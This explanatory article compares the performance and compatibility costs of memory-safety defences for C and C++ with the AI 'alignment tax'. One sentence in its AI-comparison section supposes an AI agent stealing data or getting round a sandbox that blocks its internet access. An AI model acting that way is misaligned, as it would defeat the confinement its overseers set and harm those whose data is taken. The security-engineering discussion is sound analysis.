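# Performance and compatibility costs that slowed adoption of structural security fixes

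## What a structural security fix is and what it can cost

A structural security fix is a change to a programming language, compiler, processor or system design that rules out a whole class of flaws with the same cause, whereas a patch repairs one flaw in one program. Engineers have known of structural fixes for some of the most damaging classes for decades, yet most software went without them for much of that time. The usual explanation is that the fixes slowed programs, broke existing code or required people to rewrite it.

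AI safety researchers face a similar question. They use the term "alignment tax" for the extra expense or lost performance involved in making an AI system behave as intended, and they worry that competing companies would not accept it. Computer security has a long record of engineers accepting or refusing such trade-offs.

### Reading past the end of an array

The simplest flaw to start with involves an array, a row of values that sit side by side in memory. The C function below searches an array of four numbers for x. It is a renamed version of an example from *Undefined behavior can result in time travel* (2014), by the Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen.

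```c
int v[4];

bool contains(int x) {
    for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++) {
        if (v[i] == x) return true;
    }
    return false;
}
```

C numbers the elements from zero, so the array runs from v[0] to v[3]. The loop should continue while i is less than 4, but the programmer wrote "less than or equal to", so on the fifth pass the program reads v[4], which does not exist. A simple compiler produces code that calculates where a fifth element would be and reads whatever is there, perhaps another variable or part of a password. No error appears, and if that memory happens to hold x, the function returns true.

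A write in the same place would do more harm. In *SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks and defences, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues describe how an attacker can use an out-of-bounds write to change a variable that records whether the user is an administrator, or to replace the address of the code the program will run next.

A bounds check is a test, made while the program runs, that the index lies inside the array. Here is the faulty line again with a check in front of it:

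```c
        if (i < 0 || i >= 4) trap();   /* bounds check */
        if (v[i] == x) return true;
```

On the fifth pass the test fails, and the call to trap() stops the program before the read takes place. The programmer's mistake is still in the code, and a program that used to carry on now crashes, but an attacker can no longer use the mistake to reach neighbouring memory.

Many languages insert such checks automatically, but C deliberately does not. The C standard classes the read of v[4] as undefined behaviour, meaning behaviour "for which this document imposes no requirements". Svoboda explains in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft from a study group of the C standards committee, that guaranteeing any particular outcome, even an orderly exit, would require every implementation to test each access and track the size of every array. This would conflict with C's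 goal of being fast, simple and easy to implement.

Undefined behaviour also lets compilers make programs faster, because a compiler may assume that it never happens and simplify the code. Svoboda's example is the expression (x * 4) / 4. If x is a signed integer, the compiler may replace the expression with x, because the two differ only when the multiplication overflows, and signed overflow is undefined. If x is unsigned, the standard requires the number to wrap round on overflow, so the compiler can't make this replacement. For example, when x is 2,000,000,000 on a 32-bit type, the expression equals 926,258,176. Programs in a version of C with no undefined behaviour would therefore lose some of these optimisations and also be slowed by the checks.

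The same licence can make a small bug much worse. In Chen's analysis, the search function can return true during the first four passes, but can return false only after the fifth. Because the fifth pass is undefined, a modern compiler may assume that it never happens, and so reduce the function to one statement that returns true for every x. The compiler may also delete tests that programmers write for protection. Svoboda notes that it may delete a test of the index if the test comes after the array access and its result has no visible effect.

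Reading v[4] is a spatial error because the address lies outside the object the program was allowed to access. In a temporal error, the address was once correct, but the program has since freed the memory (released it for reuse). For example, a program might free a customer's record but keep a pointer (a stored address) to it. If the same memory is then reused for a new object filled with data sent by an attacker, a program that follows the old pointer will treat that data as the customer's record. A bounds check on the new object would not catch this, because the address is within its bounds. Memory safety guarantees that a program accesses memory only within an object's bounds and before that object is freed.

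### Patching one bug and removing its class

The patch for the search function deletes one character, turning "<=" into "<". It leaves every other loop in the program unchanged, including those nobody has examined, and new code may repeat the mistake. Szekeres and colleagues consider it infeasible to find and fix all such bugs, so they argue for automatic defences.

Carbon's *Safety*, a glossary for an experimental language intended as a successor to C++, distinguishes mitigating a vulnerability, which makes an attack harder or less likely to succeed, from preventing it, which makes exploitation impossible even though the bug remains. A bounds check on every access is an example of prevention. Ensuring correctness is a stronger guarantee, because a program containing the bug does not compile. A structural fix has to prevent exploitation or ensure correctness across a whole class of bugs.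 Hardening, which adds run-time checks or barriers to existing code without changing its language, meets that standard only if the checks leave no gaps.

Memory errors are the main example because they are so common. *Adopting -fbounds-safety in practice* (Olsson and Stefanski, 2025) attributes 60 to 70% of software vulnerabilities to them. Hardware has vulnerability classes too, some of which arise from speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions ahead of time on a guess and discards the results if the guess was wrong.

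### The kinds of cost

Olsson and Stefanski, engineers at Apple, describe an extension to C that incurs most of the relevant costs at once. It is named -fbounds-safety after the compiler option that turns it on. Yeoul Na, Félix Cloutier and others proposed the design to the developers of the Clang compiler in *RFC*, aiming to eliminate out-of-bounds access as a class. When a function receives a pointer to an array, the programmer annotates the pointer with the number of elements in the array. The compiler then inserts bounds checks and rejects code that gives it too little information to do so.

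The most familiar cost is run-time overhead, the extra time that a protected program takes as a share of the unprotected program's time:

overhead = (protected time − unprotected time) / unprotected time

If a job takes 10 seconds without protection and 10.5 seconds with it, the overhead is 5%. An overhead of 100% doubles the running time. For -fbounds-safety, Olsson and Stefanski report an average overhead of 5.1% on two benchmark suites, measured in 2023. Results for individual programs ranged from −1% to 29%. The overhead was about 1% for Apple's audio encoding and decoding. Szekeres and colleagues recommend testing protections on programs that keep the processor busy, because extra computation adds little to the running time of a program that mostly waits for disks and networks. They also found that protections with an overhead above roughly 10% seldom gained wide use.

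Memory overhead uses the same formula, with bytes in place of seconds. Some protections record what each region of memory may hold, which can double the memory a program needs. Program files also grow. In Apple's tests, the code was 9.1% larger on average.

A protection has source compatibility if it works on unmodified source code. Apple's extension does not, because programmers have to add the annotations. Olsson and Stefanski estimate that this takes about one hour per 2,000 lines, or 500 hours for a million lines. That estimate comes from engineers who are recommending the extension. In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues reported that most industry experts considered any protection that required annotations impractical. Apple has since adopted its extension across millions of lines of production code, so that judgement was too sweeping, although Apple develops both the extension and the code.

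Binary compatibility means that protected code still works with compiled libraries that lack the protection. Adding bounds checks can easily break it. One method replaces each ordinary pointer with a wide pointer, which holds the address together with the upper and lower limits of the memory it may reach, and so takes three times the space. An old library that expects an ordinary pointer would misread a wide one, and a company may be unable to recompile a library it bought from someone else. Apple's design in *RFC* therefore uses wide pointers by default only for variables inside a function, which outside code never sees, and relies on annotations where pointers pass between functions. This keeps binary compatibility but requires some changes to source code.

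Adopting a structural fix takes engineers' time and can delay a release. Clang's *Adoption Guide for -fbounds-safety* recommends converting a program file by file. For each file, engineers fix the compiler errors and then the failing tests. After converting every file, they measure the program's speed and optimise where necessary.

### The alignment tax

An AI system is aligned, in one common usage, if it is trying to do what people want it to do. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum for AI safety research, defines the tax as the extra developer time, computing power and money needed to ensure that a system is aligned, plus any performance lost, compared with building an unaligned alternative. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system, but if aligning a system destroyed all of its performance, the only choices would be an unaligned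 system or none. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere between these extremes.

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises two responses to the tax that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes. The first is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The second is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah placed part of AI policy work under the first response, as a way of improving the ability to pay. Both responses have equivalents in security. A government that buys only software written in memory-safe languages gives suppliers a reason to accept the drawbacks of using them. A compiler engineer who makes bounds checks faster reduces the drawbacks themselves.

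Jan Leike wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* when ChatGPT was new and he worked on alignment at OpenAI. It divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a newly trained model well enough to release it.

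Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the percentage of extra computing an aligned model needs in use to match the unaligned one. This is the overhead formula with computing in place of time. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it does twice the work, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, it does 1.3 times the work, so the tax is 30%, not the 40% given in Leike's post. The tax can also be negative, since alignment training may make a model more useful to customers. Leike thought it had done so for most uses of OpenAI's early instruction-following models.

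The costs of a structural security fix fit this division fairly well:

| Kind of alignment tax | Cost of a structural security fix | Apple's C extension |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Run-time overhead, memory overhead, larger programs | 5.1% more run time and 9.1% more code on benchmarks |
| Development | Source changes and engineering effort | About 1 hour per 2,000 lines |
| Time to deployment | Delay while engineers convert and test the code | Conversion file by file |
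| No close equivalent | Broken binary compatibility | Largely avoided, with the help of annotations |

The last row matters because broken binaries impose costs on people who never chose the fix, such as the owners of an old library or the customers who depend on it. Leike's three kinds of cost all fall on the model's developer and users.

A tax measured against a developer's own unaligned model does not show how that developer will fare against rivals. In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished three ways a system can compete. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if it is ready sooner or not much later. Which kind matters most depends on the contest. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first project to reach a certain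 level of ability gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses that race. In a slow contest between many firms, the same delay would hardly matter, and small differences in price and quality would have time to affect the outcome. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that a tax of 1,000% could be acceptable on AI systems that do alignment research, because they are not competing for customers.

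### What the comparison covers

In AI, structural safety means a design that rules out or limits a class of harmful behaviour. Training a model against examples of the behaviour is closer to patching, since the model may still go wrong in cases the examples did not cover. Security engineers have long limited programs with sandboxes, environments that confine a program whatever it does. Carbon gives the example of an unsafe program that can run safely inside a sandbox. Denying an AI agent internet access limits it in a similar way, because the agent cannot send out stolen data, however it was trained, unless it first gets round the restriction.

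Such a bound covers one class of behaviour and does not give the system good aims. *Memory Safety An Explainer*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes memory unsafety as a well-understood problem and lists Java, Python and Rust among the languages that largely avoid it. The obstacle was the expense of replacing billions of lines of C and C++. By contrast, AI alignment mostly has no such ready remedy. Leike expected the training methods of the time to fail on models doing work that people struggle to evaluate, and said only that there might be a solution that keeps working however capable models become.

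The security record can therefore help us judge how large a burden developers will accept for a fix, in what form, and under what pressure. It cannot show that a fix for misaligned AI exists. A software company in 2013 could look up the overhead of a bounds checker before deciding against it, whereas an AI developer deciding whether to adopt an alignment fix often has to fund the research before anyone can estimate the burden.

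## Laboratory benchmarks of memory-safety protections

From the late 1990s onwards, researchers built tools to retrofit memory safety to existing C programs. In these tools, a modified compiler inserts instructions that keep records about memory and check accesses against them. When Szekeres and colleagues compared the leading tools in 2013, industry had adopted none of those that protected memory in general. The tools differ mainly in where they keep their records, which largely determines how much they slow programs down and what they break.

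### Records kept with each pointer

CCured and Cyclone, both from 2002, used fat pointers, which store bounds together with the address. Each check therefore needs only two comparisons, but fat pointers break binary compatibility. Both systems also required programmers to annotate their code, so Szekeres and colleagues considered them impractical for large programs.

CCured's designers found a way to omit most of the checks. If a program never does arithmetic on a pointer, the pointer cannot run past the end of its object, and if the program never converts the pointer to another type, it cannot misread the data stored there. About 90% of pointers in C and C++ programs meet both conditions, according to *Comprehensive Memory Safety Validation* (Huang, Payer and colleagues, 2024). The paper also reports that, in many researchers' experience, checking only the other 10% still causes substantial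 overhead. A small share of pointers can require a large share of the checks, because a single pointer that steps through an array in a loop may need millions of them.

SoftBound, from 2009, leaves the pointer alone and puts the limits in a separate table. For a pointer p into the array v, it works like this:

1. When the program sets p to point at v, the inserted code notes where v starts and ends.
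2. When the program stores p in memory, the code writes those limits into the table, in an entry that corresponds to the place where p now sits.
3. When the program loads p again, the code fetches the limits from the table too.
4. Before the program reads or writes through p, the code compares the address with both limits and stops the program if it lies outside them.

SoftBound keeps pointers at their normal size, so the layout of data does not change. But loading a pointer also requires finding its table entry and fetching two limits, and each use of the pointer adds comparisons. The average overhead was 67%. SoftBound's developers proved formally that it detects every spatial error if it protects every module of the program. An unprotected library can change a pointer without updating the table. The next check then uses the old limits and may stop the program even though the access is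 valid. Szekeres and colleagues regard such false alarms as unacceptable in production.

### Records kept with each object

Jones and Kelly's 1997 tool instead records the limits of each object when the program creates it and deletes that record when the program frees the object, so a library can move a pointer without making any record out of date.

An address alone does not show which object a pointer was meant to reach. If a pointer into v strays into the next array, the address is still valid, but for the wrong object. The tool therefore has to check pointer arithmetic instead of memory access. Whenever the program calculates a new pointer from an old one, the tool looks up the old pointer's object and tests whether the new pointer is still inside it. These lookups made programs run 11 to 12 times slower. The tool also raised false alarms, because C programs often let a pointer pass the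 end of an array without using it. Jones and Kelly allowed for one extra byte, but some correct programs went further.

Baggy Bounds Checking (2009) makes the search much faster by using extra memory. It pads every object to a power of two in size and places it at a multiple of that size. A 20-byte object, for example, gets a 32-byte slot, which might run from address 96 to 127. To find a pointer's slot, the program divides the address by 32 and drops the remainder, so address 100 is in slot 3. Adding 30 to that pointer gives 130, which is in slot 4, so the pointer has left its object. Adding 20 gives 120, which is past the end of the object but still in its padding, where there is no data to steal or damage. The tool needs to store only one small number per object, in this case 5, because 32 is 2 to the power of 5.

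This reduced the average overhead to 60%, and Szekeres and colleagues list no compatibility problem for it. However, the tool does not detect overflows that stay within a single record. For example, if a user's record contains a 16-character name followed by a variable indicating whether the user is an administrator, an overlong name can overwrite that variable. The tool cannot simply forbid pointers from crossing between variables in a record, because C lets a program move a pointer across the whole record, for example to set it to zero.

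A pointer-based tool lets a pointer go out of bounds as long as the program does not use it there. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* that an object-based tool that receives such a pointer may accept it as valid. A company therefore can't safely protect its own code with one kind of tool and a supplier's library with the other.

### Detecting the use of freed memory

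Bounds checkers do not reliably detect temporal errors. AddressSanitizer, a popular testing tool, marks freed memory in a separate map and reports any access to that memory, but the mark disappears once the program reuses the memory.

CETS, an extension of SoftBound, solves this by giving every object a number and never reusing that number. Each pointer carries the number of its object, and a central dictionary records which numbers are still valid. Suppose a customer's record is object 57. When the program frees the record, CETS cancels 57. If an attacker's data then moves into the same memory, it becomes object 58. The old pointer still carries 57, so the next attempt to use it fails.

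The dictionary check adds 48% to running time on average. Combined with SoftBound, which CETS needs for its own guarantee, the overhead is 116%, almost exactly the sum of the two separate overheads. In 2013, full memory safety for C made programs take more than twice as long to run on average, and four times as long in the worst case.

### Cheaper protections that check less

Most protections with lower overheads block particular steps of an attack and leave some memory errors exploitable. Write Integrity Testing (WIT) checks writes but not reads. The compiler determines which objects each write instruction may legitimately change. It gives each group of objects a number, marks the group's memory with that number, and inserts a check before each write. Because the analysis has to be cautious, unrelated objects can end up in the same group, and an attacker can still use a write meant for one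 to overwrite another. WIT's average overhead was 10%.

Control-flow integrity, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2005, protects only the path a program takes through its code. Programs often jump to an address held in memory, for example when a function finishes and returns to the code that called it. An attacker who changes the address can choose what runs next. To prevent this, the compiler places an identifying number next to each legitimate destination, and the program checks the number before it jumps. An attacker can still change a variable that records whether a user is an administrator, because doing so does not redirect a jump.

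The original version gave the same number to every function that the program could call through a stored address. This let engineers protect modules separately, but an attacker could substitute one of these functions for another. Its check on returns was just as loose because a function may have hundreds of callers, and the check accepted a return to any of them. A shadow stack limits each return to the actual caller by keeping a second copy of the return address and comparing the two before the function returns.

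Stack cookies are a simpler defence. The program places a secret random number between a function's local arrays and its return address, and checks the number before the function returns. An overflow that runs from an array to the return address must overwrite the number on the way, but a write that goes directly to the return address leaves the number unchanged, so the check misses it.

### The 2013 comparison

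The table gives the main results that Szekeres and colleagues collected. It includes two defences that most systems already used. Non-executable data prevents the processor from running anything stored as data, and address randomisation puts code and data at addresses that an attacker can't predict.

| Protection | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In use in 2013 | Compatibility problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
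| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | 300% | No | Compiled libraries |
| SoftBound | 67% | 150% | No | Compiled libraries |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | No | None listed |
| Abadi's control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | No | Compiled libraries, separate modules |
| WIT | 10% | 25% | No | Compiled libraries, separate modules |
| Address randomisation of the main program (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No | Needs relocatable code |
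| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No | Error handling by exceptions |
| Stack cookies | 0% | 5% | Yes | None listed |
| Address randomisation of libraries | 0% | 0% | Yes | Needs relocatable code |
| Non-executable data | 0% | 0% | Yes | Programs that generate code as they run |

Szekeres and colleagues drew their rough limit for wide adoption, an overhead of 10%, from this comparison. They also reported that some people in the industry set the limit lower, and that the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, a 2012 contest for new defences, reflected the view that average overhead should be below 5%.

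Neither number follows from the table. Every protection in use had an average overhead of about zero, and the lowest overhead among the others was 5%. The true limit could be anywhere between those figures, and 10% looks too high. The limit also applies only to software in production. AddressSanitizer slows programs by 73%, and Memcheck, a similar tool, by a factor of ten, yet these were perhaps the most widely used tools for detecting memory errors. Developers can tolerate such slowdowns while testing.

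The effects of performance and compatibility on adoption are also hard to separate. All the unused protections with overheads between 5% and 16% had compatibility problems too. Baggy Bounds Checking, the only unused protection with no listed compatibility problem, had an overhead of 60%. Incompatibility alone did not always prevent adoption. For example, vendors adopted non-executable data even though it conflicts with the way browsers run JavaScript.

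Address randomisation on Linux provides the clearest evidence that performance mattered. To move a program's main code around, engineers have to compile it as a position-independent executable, which works wherever it sits in memory. On 32-bit machines this slowed programs by 10% on average, according to Payer, who co-wrote the survey. Most Linux distributions therefore randomised the libraries, where they counted the overhead as zero, but left the main program at a fixed address, where an attacker could look for useful code. Since they accepted the same defence where they saw no overhead, the slowdown is the most likely reason they refused it for the main program.

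Szekeres and colleagues consider the overheads of WIT and control-flow integrity low. They attribute the lack of adoption instead to compatibility problems with the analysis that determines which objects or functions are legitimate targets. A precise analysis needs the whole program, but a shared library has to work with many programs, including some that do not exist when its developers compile it. Experience with operating system kernels supports this explanation, because a kernel can be linked with all its modules as a single unit, and researchers had made control-flow integrity work well there.

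### How far to trust the figures

Szekeres and colleagues took most of the overheads in their survey from the tools' developers, because several tools were not publicly available. The developers had tested their tools on different machines, with different settings and sometimes different programs, so the survey describes the figures as rough estimates. It gives the average overhead for control-flow integrity as 15% in the text and 16% in the table. Small differences, such as the one between WIT and control-flow integrity, therefore mean little. Being unavailable also prevents a tool from being adopted, however fast it is.

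SafeStack, a later protection, suggests that developers' overhead figures can be much too low for the version people can use. It moves local variables that are provably within bounds to a separate stack, where overflows elsewhere cannot easily reach them. Its inventors reported an overhead of 0.1%, but Huang and colleagues measured 11.3% when they tested the Clang compiler's version on standard benchmarks. The two versions differ, so this does not show that the original figure was wrong. But if WIT's 10% overhead had grown similarly in a commercial compiler, performance alone might have been enough to prevent its adoption.

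Huang and colleagues reduced the overhead by limiting what they protect. Their tool, DataGuard, tries to prove that every access to an object on the stack, the memory that holds a function's local variables, is safe. In benchmark programs, it proved this for over 91% of stack objects and moved them to a separate region, at an average overhead of 4.3%. The remaining objects stay exposed unless another defence covers them.

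Control-flow integrity was absent from production in 2013 but was adopted later. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) includes it in current industry best practice, along with shadow-stack-like protections built into processors. Watson and colleagues still consider it incomplete because it stops only a narrow range of attacks.

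### Moving the checks into hardware

Making data non-executable barely slows programs because the processor enforces it. Szekeres and colleagues left new hardware out of their comparison because they considered it unrealistic, but Intel soon tried it for bounds checking. Its Memory Protection Extensions (MPX), which reached the market in 2015, added instructions that compare an address with its limits. MPX also added four registers, or storage slots inside the processor, to hold those limits. Limits that didn't fit in the registers were stored in tables in memory, as with SoftBound, so pointers kept their normal size.

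The hardware made each comparison faster, but programs still had to store the limits and find them. Because programs use far more than four pointers, they spent much of their time fetching limits from the tables. In *Intel MPX Explained* (2018), Oleksenko and colleagues measured an average overhead of roughly 50%, not far below that of the software tools. MPX could not detect temporal errors, and in multithreaded programs it could miss spatial errors or raise false alarms. Some programs also needed substantial changes to use it. GCC dropped support for MPX in 2019, and the Linux kernel did the same in 2020.

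CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, avoids the tables by returning to wide pointers. It compresses the address and its limits into 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary 64-bit pointer, and the processor checks the limits on every access. The processor also attaches a hidden mark to each genuine pointer and removes the mark if a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, so an attacker can't forge one.

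CHERI's larger pointers take up more memory and more of the processor's cache, which slows programs that use many of them. Because the pointers are laid out differently, programs must also be recompiled for CHERI, and programmers must correct code that assumes a pointer fits into an ordinary integer. Such code seems to be rare. When Watson, Laurie and Richardson adapted about six million lines of desktop software in 2021, they changed about 0.026% of the lines, or roughly 1,600. Adapting software for CHERI is far less work than annotating every array, but it requires the source code and a new processor.

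CHERI processors are still hard to obtain. In February 2025, Watson and colleagues described the technology as in early industrial adoption, and partly blamed market failure for the slow uptake of strong memory safety in general. In August 2026, the developer blog mohakchugh.is-a.dev (2026) described CHERI as needing a processor that the reader probably did not have.

Temporal safety adds further overhead. In *Memory Safety at Scale*, a talk on Google's perspective, Rebert (2026) values CHERI for bringing spatial safety to old code that a company does not own and cannot change. But Rebert says that prototypes that add temporal safety in hardware, for instance by scanning memory for old pointers, "carry a heavy tax", and thinks that widespread use may require architectural breakthroughs.

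### Full memory safety for existing C today

Spatial safety now adds little overhead to some C++ code; Google measured 0.3% on its production servers. Temporal safety does not yet have such low overhead, and Rebert lists it as a remaining gap. Fil-C, a C and C++ compiler by the engineer Filip Pizlo, provides both kinds of safety on ordinary processors.

Like SoftBound, Fil-C keeps information about each pointer outside the pointer itself. *A simplified model of Fil-C* illustrates this by giving every local pointer variable a companion variable that points to a record of the memory the pointer may use. For temporal safety, Fil-C adds a garbage collector, which finds and recycles memory no longer in use. According to the Fil-C documentation, freeing an object disables every pointer to it at once. A program that then tries to use one of those pointers stops.

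The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein tried many libraries and applications with Fil-C and reports that most worked unmodified and the others were not hard to fix (Bernstein, 2025). However, the Linux news site LWN explains that code compiled with Fil-C does not link correctly with code from other compilers, so users have to recompile everything. They also cannot link in code written in Rust. Pizlo's Fil-C project presents this incompatibility as a deliberate choice, arguing that a partly memory-safe program remains unsafe because attackers can work around the protected part.

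Rebert quotes figures of one to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory for software compiled with Fil-C. The cycle figure comes from Bernstein, who ran nearly 9,000 small tests of cryptographic software compiled with Fil-C and with Clang, on the same model of processor. A Hacker News comment by thesz quotes Bernstein's finding that the Fil-C versions "typically" take between 1 and 4 times as many cycles.

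Cryptographic benchmarks may understate Fil-C's usual slowdown. Another participant in that discussion thought cryptographic code was probably close to the best case, because it spends most of its time on arithmetic in short loops and rarely creates or frees objects. Programs that constantly follow pointers could slow down more. LWN's reviewer noticed no slowdown in Bash, the Linux command shell, which spends more time running other programs than running its own code.

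The evidence for the memory figure is weaker. Graydon Hoare, the creator of Rust, wrote that the overhead "looks to be more like 3-6x", which sounds like an estimate rather than the result of a systematic test. Garbage collectors usually let some discarded objects accumulate before freeing their memory, which could account for part of the overhead.

Some of Fil-C's slowdown comes from the compiler's immaturity. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, Pizlo listed several improvements still to make. Fil-C performs two tests on every pointer load that a different design would avoid, and it passes values between functions through memory instead of registers. Pizlo expects it to become faster, but says that ordinary C and Rust will always be faster.

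In the same discussion, a critic argued that nobody should use C for a program where speed does not matter, so a slow version of C has no purpose. Pizlo replied that much of Linux consists of C programs that mostly wait for disks or devices. One of them, udevd, which responds when someone plugs in a device, showed no observable difference under Fil-C. He also pointed out that people use Python even though it is much slower than Fil-C. The 10% limit describes how much slowdown people will accept in an existing program, and they have often accepted far more when choosing the language for a new one.

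## Bounds checking measured on production servers

Most of the laboratory tools were designed to protect every pointer in a C program. Google protected a narrower part of its C++ code, the standard library's containers, which are the ready-made data structures that come with the language. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that checks on these containers reduced the performance of the company's production services by an average of 0.30%.

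### What the hardened library checks

The most familiar container is the vector, an array that can grow. A vector stores its own length, so the library can check an index without the annotation, wide pointer or separate table needed for a plain pointer, which has no length attached.

```cpp
int fromVector(const std::vector<int>& v, size_t i) {
    return v[i];      // hardened library checks i
}
int fromPointer(const int* p, size_t i) {
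    return p[i];      // no check
}
```

Google uses a hardened version of libc++, the LLVM project's C++ standard library. Besides adding the bounds check in fromVector, the hardened version stops a program that tries to read the value of an empty "optional", a container that holds either one value or nothing.

Libc++ has several levels of checking, and LLVM recommends "fast" mode for most projects. This mode contains only security-critical checks that take the same time however large the container is. When a check fails, a single instruction halts the program. This keeps program files small, but LLVM's *Finish documenting hardening* acknowledges that engineers get no details of the failure beyond a list of the functions that were running.

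Programmers only have to recompile their code to get these checks, not edit it. Files compiled with different levels of checking also work together, according to LLVM's *libc++’s ABI Guarantees*. Hardened libc++ therefore avoids the compatibility problems that Szekeres and colleagues listed in 2013 for most of the unused protections.

### The rollout

Google deployed hardened libc++ in its Chrome browser in 2022. Its servers took longer. They run on the order of 100,000 services built from about a billion lines of C++, according to Yasuda (2025), in *Safety at Scale*. Engineers there worried about crashes as well as speed, because a service that had occasionally read past the end of a vector without obvious harm would now stop every time. They rolled out the checks in three stages:

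1. They turned the checks on in tests, which exposed hundreds of unknown bugs.
2. They left the checks on in pre-production systems while developers fixed new problems and measured performance.
3. They turned the checks on in a few production services, then expanded to the rest over several months.

Each stage exposed about a thousand bugs, by Yasuda's order-of-magnitude estimate. Many bugs therefore survived both earlier stages and surfaced only in production, so running the checks only during testing would have missed them. Some were more than ten years old. Google expects the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year at its current rate of development.

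The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's own staff played the attackers, and would have prevented an earlier one. These results are better evidence of security than the number of bugs, since many bugs are of no use to an attacker.

Segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by a program touching memory the operating system has not given it, fell by 30% across production. Google attributes this to the bugs its engineers fixed. Some of these crashes may instead have been replaced by crashes of another kind, because a program that fails a bounds check also crashes, but usually with a different error. The figure also compares the same servers before and after bounds checking was added, so other improvements made in those months could have contributed.

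*Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale*, by Dionne, Rebert and colleagues at Google and Apple, reports that only five services opted out of the checks entirely, for reliability or performance reasons. Engineers can also skip the check on a single access, and had done so in only seven places. In each place, the security team had found that the code was correct but too hard for the compiler to analyse, and removed the check to recover speed.

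### What 0.3% costs

If a company runs 100,000 servers at full capacity and its programs start using 0.3% more processor time, it needs 300 more servers. For a company with 20 servers, the same increase amounts to 0.06 of a server, which it would probably never notice.

Google described its deployment as a substantial commitment of computing resources. Large operators also gain the most from reducing the overhead. Google's average overhead was 0.35% until its engineers removed one unnecessary check in libc++. That change would save 50 machines in a fleet of 100,000 servers. Google gave the fix to the LLVM project, so smaller users of libc++ benefit too.

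### How a compiler removes a check

Google gives two reasons for the low overhead: the design of the library, and the compiler's ability to remove checks that can never fail. Here is a loop that adds up a vector, with the library's check written out:

```cpp
for (size_t i = 0; i < v.size(); i++) {
    if (i >= v.size()) trap();    /* bounds check */
    total += v[i];
}
```

The loop body runs only if i is less than v.size(). Nothing changes i or the vector before the bounds check, so the check cannot fail and the compiler deletes it. The compiled program is as fast as one without bounds checks, with no loss of safety.

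If the loop instead runs up to a number n that comes from somewhere else, the check might fail, so the compiler cannot simply delete it. It can, however, hoist the test out of the loop:

```cpp
if (n <= v.size()) {
    /* run the loop with no checks */
} else {
    /* run the loop with a check on every pass */
}
```

When n is one million and valid, the program now makes one comparison instead of a million. The compiler keeps the slower loop because the original program might do useful work, such as writing to a file, before it reaches an out-of-bounds index.

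To remove some bounds checks, the compiler has to combine several facts. If the programmer has already tested that n is no larger than v.size(), and the loop runs only while i is less than n, then i must be less than v.size(). A newer part of LLVM, called constraint elimination, makes such deductions. Compiler engineers replying to Carruth, who works on compilers at Google, said it had markedly improved the removal of less obvious checks. But if the loop calls a function that might shorten the vector, and the compiler cannot examine that function, the check has to stay.

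Profile-guided optimisation reduces the time spent on the remaining checks. Engineers run the program on typical work, record how often each part runs, and give the record to the compiler. Because the record shows that the call to trap() almost never happens, the compiler moves that code away from the most frequently run instructions, leaving only a comparison and a jump that the processor can nearly always predict. The compiler can also use the record to find the small functions called most often and copy them into the code that calls them. This puts the loop condition and the bounds check side by side, which makes the check easier to remove.

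Yasuda considers profile-guided optimisation one of the big reasons for the low overhead. Google's 2024 article reports minimal overhead even without it, but gives no separate figure.

### Why the figure is so far below the laboratory ones

SoftBound's average overhead was more than 200 times Google's. Apple's C extension helps to explain the gap because it falls in between:

| Protection | What it checks | Where engineers measured it | Average overhead |
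|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBound (2009) | Every pointer in C | Benchmarks | 67% |
| Apple's C extension (2023) | Pointers in C, with help from annotations | Benchmarks | 5.1% |
| Hardened libc++ (2024) | Library containers in C++ | Google's production services | 0.30% |

Hardened libc++ checks far fewer accesses than the other two, and it doesn't look up bounds in a table. The programs also differ, since a server may spend far more time waiting for data than a benchmark does. Compilers improved between 2009 and 2024 as well.

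The evidence is clearest for the choice of programs. Apple's results differed widely between programs with the same kind of protection, so this choice alone can change an average greatly. The effect of checking only containers is harder to isolate, because Google's figure differs from Apple's in both the checks and the programs. The effect of better compilers is harder still. Measuring it would require compiling the same services with an old and a new compiler, each with and without checks. Google's published results include no such test, and the fall from 0.35% to 0.30% came from a change to the library rather than the compiler.

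One critic suggested that the 0.3% might be small only because Google's code was inefficient in other ways, which would make a little extra work hard to notice. Carruth replied that a small number of services use most of the fleet's processor time, and that large teams work constantly to make them more efficient. That is a good answer to the criticism, but even well-optimised programs wait for memory, and a processor can often do a bounds check during the wait. The figure may therefore not apply to programs that only calculate.

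Carruth's reply also gives more reason to take the five opt-outs seriously. If a few services use most of the processor time, excluding even one of the busiest could noticeably lower the average.

### How belief in a cost can preserve it

Carruth had himself expected bounds checks to slow production software too much, and in November 2024 he published an explanation of why he had been wrong. C and C++ compilers developed around code without bounds checks, so their developers had little reason to get good at removing unnecessary ones. When engineers tried adding checks, they measured the slowdown from many checks that a better compiler would have removed. The poor results persuaded people to leave checks off, so compiler developers still had little checked code to work on.

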